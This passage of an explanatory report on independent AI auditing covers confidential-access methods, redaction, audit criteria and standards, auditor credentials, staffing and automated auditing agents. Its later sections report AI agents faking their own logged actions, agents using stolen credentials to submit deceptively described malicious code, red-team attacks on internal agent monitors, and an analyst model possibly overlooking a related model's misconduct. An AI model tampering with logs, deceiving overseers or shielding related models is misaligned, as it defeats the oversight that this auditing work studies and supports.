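METR replies that OpenAI answered questions openly, supplied more data on request and set a good precedent by inviting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way. METR stands by its conclusions, and the public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI alone. But METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

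OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, but METR did not check the report's claims. Confirming them was out of scope, and METR did not see the report before publication.

### Ways to examine secret material safely

The most straightforward way to protect a developer's secrets is an on-site reading room, where auditors work on the developer's computers and take nothing away without approval. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts to visit facilities in person. Companies can do this now, and the cost is mainly travel and staff time. But the company controls the computers, so it may be able to see what the auditors search for and guess what they suspect.

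With a restricted interface, auditors can work remotely. They send an instruction, such as to fine-tune the model on certain examples, and the developer's servers carry it out and return only the result. Developers already offer customers fine-tuning in this way. An interface for studying a model's internals is harder to build, because harmless-looking results can reveal the weights. For example, if one part of a model multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results, an auditor can enter 1 and 0 to get the first weight, then 0 and 1 to get the second. In the same way, 10,000 queries could reveal all the weights of a simple layer with 10,000 inputs.

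Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer considers a request unsafe. Auditors could also design their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run those tests on the real ones. Either approach takes considerable engineering work. In 2024, Casper and colleagues still considered it an open research problem to build an interface that was both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

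A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed to keep data hidden even from the computer's owner. Velmar would load its encrypted model, and the auditor would load encrypted test questions. The chip would then issue a signed statement identifying the software inside. Before handing over their decryption keys, both sides could check that this software would release only the agreed output, such as a final score. The auditor would not see the model's weights, and could reuse the questions because Velmar would not have seen them.

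Cloud companies already rent out processors with this feature, and the loss of speed is often modest. Paying specialists to build the system and check its security costs more. Enclaves also require trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into them, especially with physical access to the machine, which Velmar would have in its own data centre. Enclaves are ready for trials with fixed tests but are less suitable for an investigation in which each question depends on the previous answer.

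Cryptographic proofs address a different worry, that Velmar might show auditors one model and sell another. Velmar would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but Velmar cannot later pretend that the code came from different weights. For each answer, Velmar would produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave that answer to that question. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. If auditors' and customers' answers came with proofs tied to the same commitment, customers would know they were using the audited model, though not that it was safe.

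Generating such a proof takes far more computing than generating the answer. Researchers have done it for smaller language models, but it is not yet practical for every answer from a frontier model. Checking a sample of answers takes less computing. Velmar could commit to its weights and record its answers in a log that the company cannot alter, and the auditor could rerun 100 random entries in the reading room. If another model had produced 5% of the logged answers, and the auditor could recognise each of these by rerunning it, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.6% (0.95^100).

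None of this technology can replace interviews with staff, so audits will still need confidentiality agreements that the company can enforce.

### What the public may read

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators can publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Krywko reports that Anthropic can still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

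A report that explained how to steal weights or build a weapon would be dangerous, so some redaction is justified. Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards made the stronger objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic makes the redactions, and almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as proprietary.

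The laws differ from these voluntary arrangements mainly in whether a public body also sees what the company removes.

| Arrangement | What the company may keep from the public | Does a public body get the full version? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act | Confidential information, and details that could endanger security or harm users | Yes, with the company's reasons for each removal |
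| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Parts of the IVO's report, though it must also publish a summary | Yes, the Under Secretary |
| California's SB 53, for developers' own published documents | Trade secrets and details that could endanger security, if it describes and justifies the redactions | Not automatically, but the developer must keep the full version for five years |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information | Not required |
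| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Not required |

The EU's rule and the FRONTIER Act give the public better protection. A company can still call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, but a regulator will see the fact and can challenge that claim. The bill would also give IVOs a right to the access they need. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the bill, says today's best independent evaluators survive "on whatever access they can negotiate".

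Companies that invite auditors voluntarily could offer similar protection by letting a referee they did not choose read the redacted passages and say publicly whether they change the conclusions. METR's statement about OpenAI's redactions partly serves this purpose, but METR negotiated those redactions itself.

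## What auditors check against and who certifies them

Even an auditor who sees everything at Velmar needs criteria to judge it by, and the choice of criteria can decide the result. Suppose two auditors examine Norvale's tool for a customer with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 400 of each are qualified. The tool selects 300 men, of whom 280 are qualified, and 255 women, of whom 180 are qualified. The first auditor divides the women's selection rate by the men's, gets an impact ratio of 0.255 ÷ 0.300 = 0.85, and passes the tool. The second finds that the tool rejected 55% of the qualified women and 30% of the qualified men, and fails it.

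Neither auditor made a mistake. But if nobody agreed the criteria in advance, Norvale can publish the first report and drop the second, and a customer who reads only that the tool "passed an independent audit" learns very little. According to the NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), the accounting firm PwC told the US government that, without accepted standards, readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did, how sure the auditor is or whether the auditor was qualified. The point is sound, although PwC sells audits and would gain from such standards.

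### Promises, processes and thresholds

AI auditors mostly use three kinds of criteria.

| Criterion | Who writes it | What the auditor asks | What a pass can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety framework | The company | Did the company keep its promises? | Weak or vague promises |
| A process standard | Usually a standards body | Does the company have suitable procedures and follow them? | A bad product from an orderly company |
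| A performance threshold | A legislator, regulator or customer | Does the measured result meet the threshold? | Harms that the test doesn't measure |

Suppose Velmar promises in its framework to test every "major" model for hacking ability before release and to add "appropriate" safeguards. It tests version 6, adds filters and documents everything. Three months later it trains the model further on code and releases the result as version 6.1, which it classes as a minor update, so nobody tests it. Even with the safeguards on, 30% of novices who use version 6.1 can break into a practice network, compared with 10% of those with only a search engine. An auditor who checks Velmar against its framework will find no breach.

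With a process standard, the auditor might also ask how Velmar decides which updates are minor, but Velmar could still pass if it had a written procedure and followed it. Version 6.1 would, however, fail by a wide margin under a threshold that barred any version from raising novices' success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

But someone has to justify the 5 points, and Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) note in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that it is often unclear whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%. Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone has learned to measure, so auditors need thresholds for those dangers and process standards for the rest.

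### What accountancy can supply

AI auditing takes much of its vocabulary from ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard. Under that standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, as Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. Velmar's framework would do badly on at least two of these. It is incomplete because it leaves out minor updates, and it is hard to understand because readers can't tell what "appropriate" means. An auditor is supposed to settle such problems before accepting the work, so a strict one would ask Velmar for better criteria or turn the job down.

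Auditors of company accounts can use established criteria issued by a recognised body. Most AI audits still use criteria written for that particular audit, so the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable. Under ISAE 3000, Norvale could calculate its own impact ratio and have the auditor check it (an attestation engagement), or the auditor could do the calculation (a direct engagement). Readers should know which kind they are getting, because a company that does its own measuring has more chances to choose favourable data.

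Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits algorithms, argues that AI auditors should not reinvent the rules on independence, evidence and reporting that accountants have already worked out. The European Commission based its rules for platform audits on the assurance standard ISAE 3000, as BABL AI had urged. But Brown himself says the accounting firms had almost no criteria for judging how algorithms behave, so each firm wrote its own. Accounting rules can make clear what auditors did and how sure they are, but can't determine how safe a model should be.

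They are also hard to apply to systems whose answers vary. An invoice shows the same amount every time an accountant looks at it, whereas a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. The criteria determine whether that one answer counts as a serious failure or a tolerable error. Brown acknowledges that auditors have not settled how many tests are enough or how to treat such variation.

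### ISO/IEC 42001 and the chain of certificates

The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI: who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, how they control data and suppliers, and how they correct mistakes. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It also chooses from a list of controls and must justify any it leaves out.

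The certificate covers this management system, not any model. Norvale could hold a valid one while its tool marked down applicants for gaps in employment, as long as staff had assessed the risk of bias by a reasonable method and kept records. Brown warns that an audit of a company's management will not catch a biased hiring model. The hospital group can learn from a certificate that somebody at Norvale is responsible for dealing with complaints, but having one is a poor reason to skip testing the tool.

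A certificate's reliability also depends on the body that issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. That standard forbids certifiers from selling advice on such systems and requires them to check each client every year and repeat the full assessment every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that certifiers must use auditors who understand AI and its risks, and must allow enough time to audit the client's systems.

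If Norvale wants a certificate that customers abroad will accept, three checks support it:

- A certifier audits Norvale against ISO/IEC 42001.
- A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, partly by watching its auditors at work.
- Accreditation bodies from other countries assess UKAS. Bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, under an arrangement that the International Accreditation Forum ran for many years.

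This mutual recognition means that a hospital in Canada can rely on a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier without paying for another audit, but only for the types of certification that the arrangement covers. The certifier examines Norvale's management and the accreditation body examines the certifier, but nobody has to test the hiring tool. Adding another body to oversee these two would not change that.

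Firms can also sell certificates without being accredited, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and check which products and offices the certificate covers.

### NIST's voluntary framework

Many American organisations instead use the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out the context and the possible harms), measure, and manage. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

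The framework has no pass mark either. NIST leaves it to laws, regulators and the organisations themselves to decide how much risk is tolerable. Velmar could follow all four functions, measure its model's hacking ability accurately and then accept a risk that most people would reject. The NTIA says that standards that explain how to measure a risk without setting a limit stay useful for longer. But it warns that complying with such a standard doesn't guarantee that a company has managed its risks acceptably.

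Another weakness of borrowed criteria is that their publisher can change them, as NIST is now doing with its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Edits to this voluntary document might change what an audit "against the NIST framework" covers, even though discrimination law stays the same. Auditors who use the framework should name the version and write down any test of discrimination separately.

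### The EU's late standards

Standards matter more in the EU because they can have legal effect. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but leaves the details to harmonised standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

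From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Norvale could comply in another way, but would have to show that its method met those requirements. Since Norvale may assess its own tool, a precise standard would also leave it less room to interpret the law in its own favour.

The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according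 to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The rest were still in development, according to the Parliament's briefing.

EN 18286 is also a process standard, so its legal force helps Norvale show that it has organised its work properly, but not that its tool is accurate or fair enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for meeting EN 18286. BSI (2026), the British standards body, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 omits some of what the Act requires of a quality management system, such as a strategy for complying with the law.

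#### Why they are late

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, gives three main reasons for the delay. The request was large and complex for organisations with limited resources. The committee responsible is one of the biggest and most varied in memory, and it has to reach consensus. The Commission also asked for standards on matters that had no established practice. Smith adds that other European standards have been late too, including one for cement whose revision has taken more than ten years.

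In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several members of the committee warned this could undermine consensus. A small group can write faster, but it may leave out people who would have objected.

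Outsiders already find the process hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had proposed in October to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

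#### How the delay moved the law

The Act's duties for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, EU lawmakers postponed them by 16 months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, lists the late standards in its preamble as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

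Lawmakers had good reason not to enforce duties that companies didn't know how to meet. But the delay also shows a risk of leaving criteria to private committees. A company on the committee that would rather not face the law yet has little reason to hurry. The work was hard enough to explain the delay even if nobody stalled on purpose.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them the presumption of conformity. Evaluators of frontier models therefore have to work from the Code, the developer's framework and their own judgement.

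### How detailed the criteria should be

Detailed, fixed criteria let buyers compare Norvale with its rivals, provided every auditor runs the same test in the same way. They also make audits cheaper because nobody has to design each one from scratch, and the savings matter most to small companies. A fixed threshold also lets an auditor tell a client that it failed without seeming to express a personal opinion.

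However, fixed criteria go out of date. An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to the NTIA. Major models appear about every 110 days, so developers would release roughly ten in that time. Companies can also train their models to pass a test they have already seen.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that writing fixed standards for AI audits is "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent documents that people ignore. The paper points out that in less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, then the ability to interpret images, then to create them. Models can also become more dangerous without changing. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model so that they could carry out plans with many steps, a use that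 earlier audits of the model had not considered. A model that can write code may pose little biological risk until someone releases better software for designing organisms.

They therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising audit methods. The board would have auditors examine both the finished model and how the company develops and monitors it, since some faults in training data leave no visible trace in the model. It would also promote a safety culture, following aviation, where auditors ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. People whom AI systems may harm would have a say in what auditors examine.

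A permanent board would probably keep up better than a committee that meets to write one document. But it would need scarce experts, and AI companies would have strong reasons to try to influence it. Frequent revisions would also make results harder to compare. If Velmar scores 80 on the 2027 test and 90 on the 2028 test, the model may be safer or the test may be easier. To address this, the board could have auditors run both tests for a year.

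The comparison with accountancy, which Manheim and colleagues also draw, has a more serious limit. Accounting boards decide how companies must measure profit, not how much profit is enough, but an AI board would face pressure to decide how much danger is acceptable. The NTIA says technical standards bodies are reluctant to settle such questions of policy and values, and may not be equipped to. It would be better for elected lawmakers, or a regulator answerable to them, to set the limits, and for the board to decide how auditors measure whether AI systems stay within them.

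Some recent legislation takes a middle course by setting flexible minimum requirements. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have an official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and let IVOs choose their methods, and California's SB 813 leaves standards and procedures to an agency. Officials can update such rules without a new law, and auditors can improve on the minimum. But if IVOs use different methods, their results may not be comparable. To allow some comparison, a regulator could require every IVO to run a few common tests, some of them secret, and let each IVO decide how to do the rest of the audit.

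Faveri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could, at a minimum, require companies to complete an assessment without prescribing its contents. This gives industry the most freedom but guarantees only that an assessment exists. Velmar could satisfy such a law with the audit that missed version 6.1.

### Who is competent to audit

For *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and CDT interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees largely agreed that auditors need technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. Few people have all three in depth, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists. Someone who studies housing discrimination, for example, may know which groups a fairness test should compare, while a statistician knows how many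 cases the test needs.

The fifteen interviewees disagreed about who should certify auditors, and some doubted that certification would raise standards enough. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because an expert in credit scoring may know little about chatbots. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and some of the interviewees' careers would benefit if auditing became a recognised profession.

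Individuals can already earn several credentials. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in AI auditing. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance, a broader subject, and BABL AI certifies algorithm auditors. These credentials can show that someone has studied the subject, but not that a particular audit team had enough time, access or independence to do its work well.

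The UK government wants AI assurance to become a recognised profession. According to Brown, the government's Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap of September 2025 committed £11 million to an innovation fund and set up a group to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies already offer AI assurance goods or services in the UK, about 80 of them specialists. Without agreed qualifications, a hospital group would struggle to tell which of them are good.

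More credentials could make this harder. Suppose one training company charges $6,000, supervises each candidate through a real audit and fails 40% of them. Another charges $500 for a weekend course and passes nearly everyone. Both call their graduates "certified AI auditors". If clients can't tell the difference, audit firms will save money by sending staff on the weekend course, and the stricter company will have to lower its standards or lose business. Faveri and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Organizations that certify companies are also tempted to lower their standards, since clients can choose the certifier that asks the fewest questions.

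Faveri and colleagues want governments to prevent this by setting minimum requirements for training and credentials. A government could, for example, reserve the title of AI auditor for people who pass a practical exam, as some countries reserve the titles of other professions. Candidates might have to find a fault that examiners had planted in one model and examine a sound model without reporting a fault that isn't there.

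## Why audits are slow and how procedures could speed them up

Even well-qualified auditors can reach the right conclusion too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have heard this sooner, but the public had to wait 113 days, about as long as a developer typically takes to release its next major model. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

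Some of this delay is unavoidable, since auditors need time to read and think. But better procedures could reduce the time they lose to negotiations, staff shortages and repeated work.

### Standard contracts and ready-made methods

Developers usually share confidential information with assessors under contracts written for that one job, according to Brundage and colleagues, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Suppose a developer and its auditor spend six weeks negotiating liability, security and the right to publish before a four-week audit. With a standard contract, they might need only a week to agree on the scope and dates, which would shorten the whole process from ten weeks to five without reducing the number of tests.

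METR studied agents at four developers in one month, which shows that one process can work for several companies. But a standard contract that every developer will sign may give auditors only the rights that the most reluctant developer accepts. The contract should therefore set minimum rights that the parties can add to for a particular audit.

Auditors also lose time designing their own methods, partly because so few standards exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. For more ordinary systems, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a ready-made procedure with four parts:

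- A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from deciding why to build a system to monitoring it in use. At Norvale, it might show that nobody had the job of checking which applicants tend to have gaps in employment.
- An interview protocol gives the auditor questions for each group involved, including managers, engineers, users and the people the system affects.
- A maturity rubric describes good practice at each stage, so the auditor can rate both how the company built the system and how well it turned out.
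- A report template, adapted from accountancy, includes recommendations for improving the system.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems: a tool that tags documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in auditing or governing AI. They found early evidence that the procedure suits different organisations and uncovers problems specific to each system. They also found that auditors need some freedom to adapt it, and that it matters when in a system's life they use it.

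The people who designed the procedure also ran these trials, so the trials don't show whether it saves time or whether other auditors would find the same problems. Kim and colleagues do not try to prove that better processes produce better systems, and they say larger and longer studies are needed. They also define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and runs the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. An auditor with a rubric may also be tempted to stop after filling in every row, even if no row covers the most serious problem.

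### How many auditors the work needs

A rough calculation suggests that basic audits of the leading developers would not need many people. Suppose five developers each make six major releases a year, and six auditors spend four weeks on each release. Six is a high figure for new models alone, but it leaves room for large updates. If a full-time auditor works 46 weeks a year:

- Work: 5 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 720 person-weeks
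- Auditors: 720 ÷ 46 = 15.7, or about 16

If auditors could reuse 40% of the work from one release to the next, they would need only 432 person-weeks, or about 9 full-time auditors. The first year would take slightly more than 10 auditors, because they would have no earlier work to reuse in each developer's first audit.

Velmar's auditor could reuse the 50 practice networks, the results from volunteers who had only a search engine, and the notes on who approves releases, but not the old model's scores. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. But reusing work also preserves its mistakes. If a faulty setup made one practice network impossible to break into, every later model would seem a little safer than it was.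 Auditors should therefore redo a random part of the reused work each time and replace any tests that may have leaked into training data.

Some periods are also busier than the average. Sixteen auditors can form two teams of six, with four people left over. If three developers release models in the same month, one must wait or accept a smaller team.

Deeper audits would take many more people than this estimate. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and the same arrangement at five developers would take 30. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise "that role can't be audited". This may be too strict, since one experienced engineer can often review several kinds of work, but six people clearly couldn't cover a whole frontier developer. If 20 specialists spent 16 weeks a year on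 each of the five companies, that would add 1,600 person-weeks, the work of about 35 full-time auditors. These auditors would not be interchangeable, because a security engineer can't do a biologist's work.

More staff would not remove all the uncertainty. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so another auditor could not build on that evidence without getting access too.

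A consortium can bring specialists together faster than one firm can hire them. Anthropic already uses SecureBio as an evaluator alongside METR and Accenture. Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation with endorsements for particular specialisms, so that a biologist could qualify to examine biological risks without learning to audit a data centre. But if each member examines only its own part, the consortium may miss risks that arise when the parts are combined. One lead auditor should be responsible for the overall conclusion and have time to test how the parts interact.

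Small teams can still do useful work if the question is narrow. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. At three to six person-weeks per company, this is an efficient way to find faults, but a search this short cannot show that few remain.

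### Early access and shared computing

If Velmar hands over its finished model two weeks before the launch, its auditor cannot complete a four-week audit in time. Velmar could delay the launch, or it could give the auditor earlier versions while training continues. With those versions, the auditor could build the tests and learn how the model behaves in advance, then use the last two weeks to check what had changed. Early access would also help with risks inside the company. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous before then.

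But an early version may behave differently from the finished one. Velmar could train the model to pass the tests it failed earlier without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor should keep some tests secret until the final version is ready, and repeat the most important earlier tests on it.

Computing is a smaller obstacle for the industry than for individual auditors. METR used about $400,000 of free credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. If each of the 30 audits in the calculation used as much, the total would be $12 million a year. Companies that spend billions on AI could easily afford this, but few universities could. OpenAI also had to raise the limits on how fast METR could use its model, or the analysis would have taken much longer.

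A shared pool of credits would let smaller auditors run large tests, but free computing can make them careless. METR was slow to notice the theft of its access key partly because it wasn't paying for the computing, according to The Stack. METR had also grown used to error messages about its usage limits, so these did not alarm anyone. The pool's operators should send auditors regular statements of their usage, even if the auditors never have to pay.

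### One file of evidence for several laws

Some developers will soon have to satisfy several sets of outside assessors at once, under the EU's Digital Services Act and Code of Practice and Illinois's SB 315. Business customers may want a certificate as well. Most of these requirements have not taken effect, so any estimate of the burden from the overlap is still a guess.

Suppose Velmar faces three audits of 24 person-weeks each, and each auditor would spend 14 of those weeks collecting the same evidence: which versions exist, how they performed in tests, who can access the weights and what incidents have occurred. If one team collected this evidence for all three audits, the total work would fall from 72 person-weeks to 44 (14 + 3 × 10). Each auditor would still assess the evidence against a different law.

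The file would have to meet the strictest and broadest of the three sets of requirements. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would cover only certain catastrophic risks, so a file compiled for it would contain little about how ChatGPT's search service affects elections.

Sharing also makes auditors less likely to catch what others missed. If each of three independent teams had a 10% chance of overlooking a hidden model, all three would overlook it only 0.1% of the time (0.1^3). If they all relied on one team's list of models, the chance would be 10%. Real teams tend to have similar blind spots, so the difference is probably smaller, but it is large enough to justify some duplication. Each auditor could be allowed to question what is in the file, repeat a random sample of the tests and interview a few employees separately.

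### Matching the review to the change

Not every change at Velmar deserves a full audit. Brundage and colleagues would use their assurance levels to set the general depth by how advanced a developer is, and then combine three kinds of review. Periodic reviews examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Event-triggered reviews follow new releases and serious incidents. Continuous monitoring uses software to watch things that can change at any time, such as a model's settings and its answers to customers. At Velmar, the three might work like this:

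| What happens | What the auditor does | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A year passes | Reviews decision-making, security and safety culture | Months |
| Velmar finishes a new model, or gives its internal agents wider permissions | Tests the model and its safeguards | Weeks |
| An agent attacks another company | Establishes the basic facts, then investigates the causes | Days, then months |
| Nothing unusual | Compares settings and answers with those in the last audit automatically | Minutes each day |

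The third row follows METR's advice to begin with a narrow investigation. The deeper investigation may never happen once news coverage fades, so the contract should set a date for it.

Someone also has to decide which changes are major. Velmar called version 6.1 a minor update, and nobody tested it. A short test of every update would be safer than relying on the company's label. Suppose Velmar's current model, with its safeguards on, breaks into 10% of practice networks. The auditor tests each updated model on 20 networks and orders a full audit if the model breaks into at least four. An update that raised the rate to 30% would trigger an audit 89% of the time, and one that changed nothing would trigger one 13% of the time. Lowering the trigger to three networks would catch 96% of the dangerous updates but also trigger full audits for 32% of the harmless ones. The right trigger depends on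 how bad it would be to miss a dangerous update and how many auditors are free.

Continuous monitoring depends on accurate records, which AI agents may tamper with. In over 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed at OpenAI, agents had faked some of their own recorded actions, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but METR acknowledged that more ambitious tampering might leave no trace. METR has since argued that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as other security-critical systems. Auditors therefore have to test the monitoring system too, as METR did in its three-week exercises.

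#### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. In March, for example, Velmar's auditor might conclude that the company's safeguards keep the model from giving novices meaningful help with break-ins. The report could say that this conclusion lapses if:

- the model's weights change
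- Velmar gives the model a new tool, such as web browsing
- Velmar loosens a filter or stops monitoring accounts
- someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards
- six months pass without a new review

Velmar would have to report the first three, and automated checks could catch some changes it failed to report. A public register would then mark the finding as lapsed, so a customer who looked it up in July would not rely on a conclusion about a product that no longer existed. A lapsed finding may still be correct, and the auditor may need only a day to renew it.

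Frequent small changes can quickly undermine a finding. If Velmar changed something every week, and each change had a 5% chance of making the conclusion wrong, the conclusion would have a 44% chance of still holding after 16 weeks (0.95^16). The public waited about 16 weeks for METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models. But if the conditions are too strict, almost every finding will be marked as lapsed and readers will start to ignore the label. The auditor should choose conditions that would change the conclusion, and explain each choice so that others can challenge it.

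### Automated auditing agents

AI agents could save the most time, because they can run thousands of tests without waiting for a person. Anthropic released a free tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant that discovers fraud while doing a company's accounts. An investigating model works out the details and talks to the model being tested, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The investigating model can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other worrying behaviour. People then read the conversations with the worst scores. In its first trial, Anthropic used 111 situations to test 14 models.

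Anthropic followed Petri with Bloom, which takes a single behaviour, generates many situations that might provoke it and measures how often it occurs. A later version of Petri is designed to make its situations more realistic, because models that recognise a test may behave differently.

Experiments with planted faults best show how much such agents find. A related agent that Anthropic built to assess its Claude 4 models found seven of ten planted habits. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded in only 58% of runs even with its best tool, so an auditor who relied on it alone would miss a lot. It was also allowed ten guesses per model, so even when it was right, a person might have to rule out nine wrong answers.

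Every model in those tests had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a sound model. This false alarm rate matters because serious faults are probably rare. Suppose 5 of 100 model versions have a serious hidden fault, and an agent flags 60% of the faulty versions and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 3 faulty versions and 9 or 10 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be real. People would have to investigate 12 or 13 versions instead of 100, but they would miss the other two faulty ones. Agents are therefore more useful for choosing which models people should investigate first than for showing that a model is sound.

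Auditors also use agents to read evidence. The agents METR used in the Hugging Face investigation wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says that without them it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. But the agents made errors. One, for example, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

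The choice of model made this worse. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol as its analyst, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it often accepted the attackers' view of events. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. METR found no sign that either analyst had lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if one had.

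Any audit where a model judges itself or a closely related model has a serious weakness, because the auditor and the audited model may share blind spots even if neither is deceptive. A deceptive model might also recognise and protect models related to it. Using another company's model would help, but few developers would want to send their unreleased models' raw reasoning to a rival. An open-weight model could run on the developer's own computers, which would keep that reasoning private, but it would probably be less capable than the model it was examining.

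Auditors can measure the reliability of whichever model they use. They could add 20 transcripts with known misconduct to the collection and see how many the agent reports. If it reports 16, it probably misses about a fifth of similar cases, though perhaps more of the subtle ones. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the agent classified as harmless. If they read 300 and find nothing, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the rest could still contain misconduct, or as many as 1,000 transcripts in a collection of 100,000.
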